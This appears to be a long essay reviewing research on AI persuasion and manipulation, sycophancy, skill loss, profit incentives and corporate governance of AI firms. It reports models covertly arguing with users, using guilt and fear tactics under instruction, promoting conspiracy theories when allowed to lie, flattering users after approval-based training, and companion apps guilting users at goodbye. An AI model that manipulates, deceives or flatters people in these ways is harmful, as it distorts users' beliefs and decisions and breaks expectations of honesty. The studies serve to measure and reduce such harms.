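*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, and the researchers paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

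| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. Their results improved slightly, but the improvement could be chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

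The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come mainly from making more claims. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

In a final experiment, participants could give some or all of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude or to a professional canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a chat about something else, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and Claude by about 21p.

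The effects faded within months. When the team contacted participants in the opinion experiments in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new gift after about four and a half months. The fading matters less to a campaign that reaches voters the night before an election than to one that hopes to change a country's outlook.

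AI models also persuade people more effectively than standard campaign advertisements, a form of influence that people already tolerate. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found this when it tested seven models in experiments with 19,145 responses. Someone who excuses manipulative adverts because they are weak could not excuse these systems for the same reason.

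### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, people had agreed to a conversation that the persuader could steer. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion by a chatbot that people were using for their own purposes. They built the chatbot, recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, it covertly argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other users had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them took part in a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

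Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point after the covert argument and by 21 points after the open conversation. The one-point shift is uncertain enough that there may have been no effect, although the shift on the full set of questions was just large enough to be statistically significant.

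The covert chatbot had few chances to argue about basic income. It raised the subject in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it do so, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to talk about economics. When it did raise the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose habits gave it more openings were no more persuaded than the rest. Compared with users of the unmodified chatbot, users of the covert one were also slightly more likely to find it biased and less willing to keep using it.

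The experiment does not show that secrecy caused the weak effect, because the open conversation was also longer, stuck to one subject and ended moments before people gave their answers. Among users with an opening for the covert argument in the last 24 hours, the effect was about 0.1 standard deviations, three times the overall figure. If the open conversation's effect faded as quickly as those Hackenburg and colleagues followed up, only about 0.05 standard deviations would remain after ten months.

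An AI's influence depends on how many people it reaches as well as how far it moves each of them. Moving everyone by 1 point changes as many minds as moving one user in 21 by 21 points. Few people seem to raise politics with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that elections or voting came up in about half a per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. A company that could argue covertly with every user might therefore change more votes than one that waited for users to ask, even if it moved each of them less. In the invented election, 6,000 voters out of a million were enough for a persuasion service to change the result. But the researchers chose basic income as the topic because opinions on it should be easy to move, and they expect less effect in a heated election.

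In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world, although every campaign and intelligence agency can now use the technology. Successful covert influence would be hard to spot, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence by itself. The eight-week experiment gives a better reason for scepticism, because the researchers knew who had received the covert arguments. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also expects real influence to be harder to achieve than the studies suggest.

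A clothes shop has much less trouble starting a sales pitch, since a customer who opens its chat window has already raised the subject. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), which reports an experiment with a simulated online shop, points out that people can scroll past or block an ordinary advert but can't so easily separate a sales pitch from the advice it comes with. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that AI can get people to buy things. The weak result on politics therefore offers little reassurance about AI sales assistants.

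### Manipulating often and manipulating well

A model can use manipulative tactics without changing anyone's mind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measured the use of such tactics separately from their effect, in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Two groups discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the company's model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. For one group, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the other, they gave it the goal without prescribing tactics and told it not to deceive. A third group read one-sided information cards instead.

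In the policy discussions, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it had instructions to manipulate, and 8.8 per cent did even when it had only the goal. Manipulating more often rarely made the model more effective. On policy, both versions changed more minds than the cards did, and neither clearly beat the other. The version told to manipulate did better on a few measures, such as strengthening people's existing preference for an investment and reversing their preference between supplements.

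Appeals to fear and guilt, among the most common tactics, were associated with smaller changes of mind, while disparaging outsiders and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with larger ones. These correlations do not establish causation. For example, the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, and the results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States, so a developer can't safely assume that results for one subject in one country will hold elsewhere. The funds, supplements and political charities were invented, and participants risked only small bonuses. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's announcement of the findings, King (2026) warns that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Akbulut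 and colleagues did not test highly personalised attempts to exploit vulnerable people, such as those the sales assistant makes.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The same persuasive ability can do good. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced Americans' belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20 per cent on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. The chatbot answered the specific evidence each person gave, which few friends or relatives have the knowledge or patience to do.

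The original experiment may have exaggerated the change, because people rated their belief only after writing out the evidence for it, which might have made them sound more convinced than they usually were. *Just the Facts* (2026), a replication, addresses this by having some people give the rating first. It also includes a comparison group that chats with the AI about an unrelated topic. The basic finding has held up well. Velez and colleagues cite an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials, which is larger than the effect of their own open conversation.

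AI is good at refuting conspiracy theories, but it can also spread them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told models to argue for or against it. When the models were allowed to lie, arguments against the theory had no consistent advantage over arguments for it in changing average belief. People who heard the case for the theory trusted AI more afterwards than those who heard the case against it.

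In the experiments, telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and correcting people afterwards reversed the effect on their beliefs. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracies. But these safeguards depend on whoever controls the model, and someone who wants to mislead people can leave the instruction out.

### Asking AI to decide

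Besides persuading people, an AI system can do their thinking for them, often because they ask it to. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during a week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, the team had other Claude models rate the conversations for their potential to distort users' beliefs, moral judgements or actions.

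Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might have severely distorted someone's view of reality, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe cases, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software.

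Some users asked Claude what to write at every step of a romance, and it wrote complete messages and told them how long to wait before sending them. Others asked whether a partner was abusive or a narcissist and accepted its judgement. False beliefs most often arose through sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what pleases them rather than what is true or good for them. For example, Claude agreed with some people that their families or governments were conspiring against them.

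The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, since they could not see what people did next. They found signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had taken actions that did not reflect their values in 0.018 per cent. Some people who sent a message Claude had written regretted it at once and said it did not sound like them. The true figures are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

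In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to distort users' judgement got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which someone had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had apparently made moral judgements or taken actions that did not reflect their own values, which they often regretted. High ratings are therefore weak evidence that a product has left its users' judgement intact.

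Among conversations that users rated, the share of such conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether it rose because the models changed, the users changed, or different kinds of people left ratings. They also looked at each conversation separately, so they can't say whether someone who asked Claude for a verdict was worse at judging people months later.

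### Skills that fade or never form

The best-known study of skill loss at work is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). It examined four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. It covered 1,443 examinations that doctors did without AI, some in the three months before the centres introduced it and the rest in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

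A drop of that size within months, among experienced doctors, is worrying. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and other changes at the centres, such as heavier workloads or different patients, could explain part of the drop. The finding also concerns examinations done without AI, so a hospital that always ran the software might still find more growths than it used to.

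A randomised experiment with nearly a thousand pupils in a Turkish high school gives firmer evidence about learners. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) let some pupils practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot. These pupils solved 48 per cent more practice problems than pupils without AI, but then scored 17 per cent worse on an exam taken without AI. This is close to what Ess calls no-skilling. Other pupils used a version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of answers. They did far better in practice than pupils who had practised without AI, and about as well in the exam.

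The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, reviews this field and treats the evidence as early. It cites the Polish result and warns of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it enough. It describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. It finds the evidence on AI companions mixed, with some studies linking heavy use to loneliness and others finding no harm or even a benefit.

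These studies of missed growths and mathematics exam results don't measure practical wisdom, so they don't show that a judge who relies on software would get worse at sentencing. Sharma and colleagues worry only about losing the skills people need to see their situation accurately and act on what they value, and nobody has yet tracked those skills over years of AI use.

### What the measures miss

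A change of opinion on a questionnaire may not lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 people, that measured both attitudes and behaviour. AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but how much it changed attitudes did not predict how much it changed behaviour. A developer that measures only changes in opinion could therefore miss a model that is unusually good at getting people to act, or worry about one that isn't.

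People also behave differently when they know someone is studying them. Participants in the eight-week experiment knew they might encounter persuasive material, which may have made them more wary. In the debate experiments, paid volunteers may have read the AI's long replies more patiently than they would at home. They may also have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, although that would hardly explain an effect still detectable months later.

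The largest gap in the evidence is about what happens when many AI systems push opinion in the same direction. In the debate experiments, each person heard one side from one partner. Outside the laboratory, two rival campaigns with equally good chatbots might largely cancel each other out. But if the few models that most people use shared a slant, nobody would be arguing the other side, and a user who checked one chatbot's answer against another's would find the same slant in both. Testing this would mean altering several popular assistants at once, which would affect millions of people who had not agreed to take part.

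### What the evidence means for autonomy

Open argument with many factual claims moved people much further than covert hints did, and manipulative tactics added little. A developer therefore can't use a single test to find both the most persuasive systems and the most manipulative ones. It could probably train its models not to use guilt or fear and lose hardly any persuasive power. Withholding models simply for being persuasive would also mean withholding the ones that talk people out of conspiracy theories.

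Persuasion by facts can still bypass someone's reasoning. A person who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes can't check them, and the debate experiments suggest that she can't sense which ones are false. Comparing the effects of true and false claims would show whether listeners' reasoning protects them. Costello's experiments come close to that comparison, and in them reasoning gave listeners rather little protection until the models were required to be accurate. On Klenk's theory, the chatbot that picked whichever draft would change a person's mind most was manipulating people even when every draft was true, because it chose without regard for whether the reply gave them a good reason.

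The results on covert persuasion weaken one version of Pettit's worry. At present, a company that secretly instructed its chatbot to push a policy would gain little and put off some users. Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could detect this by sending the chatbot the same questions over time and comparing the answers. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and they accept that their result may understate what a determined company could do. A company could also train a model for persuasion, which made models more effective in the 2025 experiments.

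None of these experiments tested offers timed for a sleepless night, so they can't show how well the sales assistant would work. The better it works, the greater the danger, though the woman's complaint that the shop used her doesn't depend on its effectiveness.

The people who asked Claude to judge their partners or write their messages handed those decisions over without being manipulated. They may have lost some autonomy by doing so, and the question is whether they could still make those decisions well on their own. The Turkish experiment suggests that this depends heavily on design, because the chatbot that gave hints avoided most of the harm done by the one that gave answers. This supports changing such products more than withholding them, at least until someone finds an important kind of judgement that careful design can't protect.

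## Whether profit favours manipulative and dependence-forming AI

Careful design helps only if companies have a reason to choose it. A chatbot that gives pupils hints may teach them more than one that gives answers, but pupils may still choose the one that gives answers when their homework is due the next day. Many critics think the whole market similarly rewards products that flatter people and keep them coming back, even when nobody at the company wants to hurt anyone.

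### How approval turns into flattery

The argument has four steps:

1. A chatbot company earns more when people use its product more, whether they pay a subscription, see adverts or simply add to the audience that impresses investors.
2. People go back to a chatbot they enjoy talking to.
3. The company trains its model partly on what users like. The model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common.
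4. The company tries new versions on some of its users and tends to release the one they like best and return to most.

Suppose a man describes a quarrel with his sister. An honest answer suggests that he apologise, and a flattering one tells him he did nothing wrong. Of 100 users in his position, 60 approve of the flattering answer and 50 approve of the honest one. That gap is small, but training can enlarge it. In a common form of this training,

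odds of flattery afterwards = odds before × e^(d/β),

where e is about 2.72, d is the difference between the two answers' average scores, and β sets how firmly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Here d is 0.1. A model that used to flatter half the time will flatter 73 per cent of the time if β is 0.1, and more than 99 per cent if β is 0.02. Taking 0.1 off the score for unearned praise would bring it back to half. The company can therefore get a flatterer without asking for one, simply by failing to reward anything that pulls the other way.

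### Flattery in experiments

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models on thousands of personal questions and statements. The models endorsed people's actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. The tests included 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers asked whether they had behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had decided that all of them had, but the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the tests ran between March and August 2025, so newer models may do better or worse.

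In one of the team's experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering chatbot rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than those who got a critical one, and were 10 per cent less willing to make amends. When participants wrote letters to the other person, half of those who had been flattered apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the rest. Participants nevertheless rated the flattering chatbot's replies as better, and many called it objective. They also trusted it more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again.

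The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral chatbot, so criticism may have caused some of the difference by making people more contrite. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral version in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. For three weeks, 1,364 people discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Those with the flattering chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with other people and were no less humble about their opinions.

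Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three kinds without labels and choose one to continue with. The flattering chatbot was chosen by 54.6 per cent, mostly because people found it easy to talk to and felt it understood them. That is a large lead among three options, but it would still leave nearly half the market to the other two. People also seem to want only so much flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users gave an objective assistant 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and an ordinary one 4.41. The ordinary assistant, already rather sycophantic, also scored higher than two versions the researchers told to flatter.

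### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI went through all four steps in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

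OpenAI then tested the new version with a small number of users, who preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to praise people and keep them talking. OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test that might have supported their concern, and the company released the new version.

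The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained that the model called them geniuses. When one user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It later described the release as "the wrong call".

Customers can evidently reject flattery within days when it is crude enough to be funny, but they are less likely to notice a milder form. Altman acknowledged that the version OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic, but it was better at mathematics and coding than earlier versions, and the company kept it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some might have become ill anyway, but the cases do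 not show how many.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the update, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change should reduce praise that people get tired of, but it won't necessarily stop them from growing attached to a chatbot.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which agreed with users less readily and pushed back against delusions. Some users said they had lost a friend, and the company quickly restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

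OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, six months after its first attempt. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that officials had also found its harmful effects difficult to contain. One man, who said the model had talked him out of suicide, called its removal evil. Others tried to build their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. OpenAI did withdraw a popular product that worried it, but only when almost everyone had moved to something else.

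### Selling companionship

A company that sells AI companions depends more directly on attachment. Replika, an app for creating an AI friend, used OpenAI's technology in 2020. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that many users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, some users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. Such customers are valuable to a seller because they will tolerate a lot before leaving.

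OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. By October 2025 it was planning to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues, examined 1,200 user goodbyes on six popular companion apps. In about 40 per cent of cases, the app responded with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, these replies increased engagement after the goodbye up to fourteenfold, mainly through curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. They also made people more likely to want to quit the app altogether. One of the six apps used no such tactics, so a companion business can operate without them.

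Evidence of lasting harm is weaker. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people talk to chatbots more. But if heavy use causes some of the harm, the users the company hurts most are also its best customers by its usual measures.

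### Adverts and commissions

In early 2026 OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT for American users of its free plan and cheapest paid plan. It promised to label them and to keep advertisers from influencing the answers. Separating adverts from answers protects against the crudest bias, but a company that sells advertising still earns more when conversations last longer.

Anthropic publicly refused this source of income in *Claude is a space to think* (February 2026), which said that Claude would stay free of adverts. It gave the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without adverts would explore possible causes, while one with adverts would also have a reason to look for a sale. The clothes shop's AI sales assistant exploits that kind of remark. However, Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and subscribers, so the refusal cost it less than it would have cost a company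 with hundreds of millions of free users. Anthropic also did not rule out adding adverts later, but promised to explain its reasons if it did.

Anthropic did not rule out agents that shop on a user's behalf. OpenAI had introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, charging the merchant a fee on each sale. An agent that works on commission earns nothing by telling a user that her old coat is fine. It may also earn more from one coat than another, and she would find it hard to tell whether this influenced its recommendation because she never sees the coats it passed over.

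| Source of income | What brings in more money | Where the user may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | Renewals | She would be better off leaving |
| Adverts | Attention and clicks | A short answer would serve her better |
| Commission | Completed purchases | She should buy nothing, or buy elsewhere |
| Business contracts | Results that the business measures | The business gains at her expense |

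Subscriptions look healthiest in this comparison, but only for a product that people can judge for themselves and give up easily.

### Customers who check the results

Business customers give developers a reason to make accurate models. A firm that uses AI for its accounts will eventually discover any wrong figures. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) notes that companies are Anthropic's biggest customers and cites a survey by the consultancy Bain in which many businesses said they had not got the value they expected from AI. Businesses that are disappointed with AI are unlikely to pay extra for a model that flatters them.

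This pressure protects whoever pays and can check the result. The clothes shop is also a business customer, and it can see from its sales figures that the assistant works. It would complain as quickly as the accounting firm would, but its complaint would be that the assistant failed to exploit tired people. Selling to businesses may therefore make a developer less likely to manipulate its own customers, while giving it a reason to help them manipulate the people they sell to.

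### The price of a lawsuit

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI separately in state court. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about the chatbot's safety. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). The states want penalties, damages and changes to the product, and some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models.

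*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants policies that cover every AI company. OpenAI also said that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. A small number could still spend hours on it, and the suits are about them.

The states have yet to prove their case, and it may be hard to prove that OpenAI meant to build an over-agreeable chatbot. OpenAI describes the GPT-4o update's behaviour as an unintended result of training. But it also says it released the update after testers had expressed doubts, and that decision would be easier to challenge.

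Lawsuits can make manipulation expensive. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to children. It then urged its competitors to adopt similar safety measures, which suggests that a company forced to restrain itself soon wants its rivals to follow the same rules. In a case unrelated to child safety, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of stealing their books to train its models. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm* reports that experts believe losing in court could have ended the company.

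Even so, manipulation may be profitable. Suppose a feature earns a company $1 billion a year for five years, and there is a one-in-four chance that the company will then have to pay a $10 billion penalty. The expected penalty is $2.5 billion, half of what the feature earned, and the company pays no penalty if nobody notices the manipulation.

### Restraint that pays

A company can behave well out of self-interest if honesty attracts customers and manipulation leads to lawsuits. In the *Groundwork*, Kant gives the example of a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. His customers get honest service, but Kant thought his conduct has no moral worth if he is honest only because it is good for business.

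A customer may not care about a shopkeeper's motives as long as the price is fair. She has reason to care once cheating becomes more profitable than honesty, and his good behaviour while honesty is profitable does not show what he would do then.

A company's decisions reveal something about its motives when they cost it money. Anthropic's refusal to drop its two limits for the Pentagon, at a possible cost of several billion dollars, is much better evidence of moral restraint than its refusal of adverts, though it may also have earned the company goodwill among engineers and customers. Motives are usually mixed, and a society that wants shoppers left alone can also make restraint profitable by law, without waiting for companies' motives to improve.

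### Whether a company may give up profit

In practice, American courts leave directors a great deal of freedom, although many people believe that directors have a legal duty to make as much money as possible. Under the business judgment rule, judges presume that directors are serving the company if they inform themselves, act in good faith and have no personal stake in the decision. In 1968 an Illinois court dismissed a shareholder's suit against the Chicago Cubs, whose president refused to install lights for night games although every other major-league baseball team played at night. He thought baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would spoil the neighbourhood. The court accepted that protecting the neighbourhood might be good for the club in the long run.

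The rule gives less protection to directors who are frank about their motives. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled largely against the two directors who controlled the classified-advertising site Craigslist and had openly defended a policy of not maximising the company's value for its shareholders. The supplier of the sales assistant would therefore be legally safer saying that it dropped the product to protect its reputation than saying that the product was wrong but would have made shareholders permanently richer. The law encourages companies to describe moral restraint as good business, which makes the two even harder for outsiders to tell apart.

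A public benefit corporation has more freedom. In Delaware, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic, for example, promises in its charter to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". But only shareholders, not customers, can sue over the balance, and they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less.

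Anthropic also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust and gave its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, the power to choose a majority of the board. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* calls the trust a promising but unproven early step, particularly under pressure from shareholders. Governance Intelligence describes a paper arguing that investors can still override such directors. This protects investors from severe losses, but may also stop the directors from putting safety first when it matters.

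Anthropic came under pressure from public shareholders on 19 November 2026, when its shares started trading after what the Associated Press called the biggest IPO ever. On the same day, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, published *Public Good or Private Gain?* by Maroussia Lévesque (2026), a law professor at Queen's University. The report compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest", whatever their legal form. The main reason is the high cost of building AI. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it has to keep investors willing to pay.

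OpenAI's history fits this account. It began as a nonprofit, later limited what investors could earn, and in December 2024 proposed to free its business from the nonprofit's control. Its leaders said they needed the change to raise more money, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026). After strong opposition, OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, but the nonprofit kept the power to appoint its board.

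Lévesque's "any" goes too far, because Anthropic resolved the tension in its dispute with the Pentagon the other way. Three companies are also too few to isolate the effect of legal structure, and Google, an ordinary corporation with no trust or special charter, briefly withheld Gemini 4 Argon. The weaker conclusion, that structure alone does not force a company to keep its promises, is well supported.

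A listing may give outsiders some new power. In *Coming Soon* (2026), Lévesque expects it to weaken the incentive to put mission above profit, but also to open the way for activist shareholders and stricter disclosure under securities law. A pension fund should easily meet the $2 million threshold. Disclosure may be less useful, because Saeri, Graham and colleagues estimate in *Unmitigated?* (2026) that 62 per cent of the world's 1,000 largest listed companies publicly acknowledge no AI risks.

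*Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, suggests that the people and firms around a private AI company may threaten its mission more than shareholders do. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to dismiss him, later wrote in an article quoted by *Time* that self-regulation would prove unenforceable "under the pressure of immense profit incentives".

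Anthropic's listing gave its staff a lot to lose. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company was asking job applicants how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. One applicant wrote anonymously that they had answered honestly, "no, I would not be happy if the stock went to 0".

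## Whether past refusals to build or sell a technology lasted

Staff and investors with a lot to lose will press a company to reverse an expensive refusal. Scientists, companies and governments have refused to build or sell tempting technologies before, and what they did afterwards gives some idea of how well such refusals last.

### What counts as a refusal

A past refusal is useful evidence only if the technology was feasible and somebody wanted it. For example, the physicist Edward Teller planned a nuclear bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and nobody built it, but it probably had no military use.

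The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* is by AI Impacts, a group that researches the likely effects of advanced AI. It collects only cases in which someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because it would harm others. The supplier of the AI sales assistant would qualify if it dropped the product for the shoppers' sake.

AI Impacts has investigated three cases so far. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, and that deliberately infecting volunteers with covid to test vaccines might have saved a similar sum and at least 100,000 lives. The third case, nuclear power in countries that turned against it, is worth a few billion dollars a year. However, most of these gains would have gone to society at large. Korzekwa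 (2023) notes in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* that it isn't clear Pfizer would have earned much more by having its vaccine two months earlier. The cases are therefore weak evidence about what a company does when it would keep the profit itself.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed or abandoned, though he says many need much more analysis. Some are plainly poor evidence. Maas writes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Nuclear weapons are better evidence, since they work and governments want them. Maas counts between 31 and 38 national programmes that states started or considered, most of which they abandoned.

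Maas also argues that people underestimate how often restraint succeeds, because history books give far more coverage to weapons that somebody built than to weapons that nobody built. The effect could be large. If inventors pursued 70 of 100 tempting technologies and refused 30, and historians could find all 70 that were pursued but only 10 of the refusals, they would calculate a refusal rate of 10 in 80, or 12.5 per cent, instead of the true 30 per cent.

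Lists of past refusals can also overstate how often restraint lasted. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them, so for years the treaty looked more successful than it was. People looking for examples of restraint also tend to be generous about what counts. Nobody can work out a success rate from such lists, but individual cases can still show why a refusal held or failed.

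### Genes, clones and lasers

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying, for example, genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. The request was not legally binding. Scientists risked losing only some months of work and perhaps the credit for a discovery, and by all accounts they complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The pause had lasted seven months, and Berg's group had always meant it to be temporary.

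Human reproductive cloning has been off limits for much longer. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned it. Nearly thirty years later, nobody has shown that a cloned child exists, although a company linked to a religious sect claimed to have produced one in 2002. Some demand probably exists, since people pay about $50,000 for a clone of a dead dog. But the bans have never been tested by a safe and reliable method. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and no respectable doctor would take that risk with a child.

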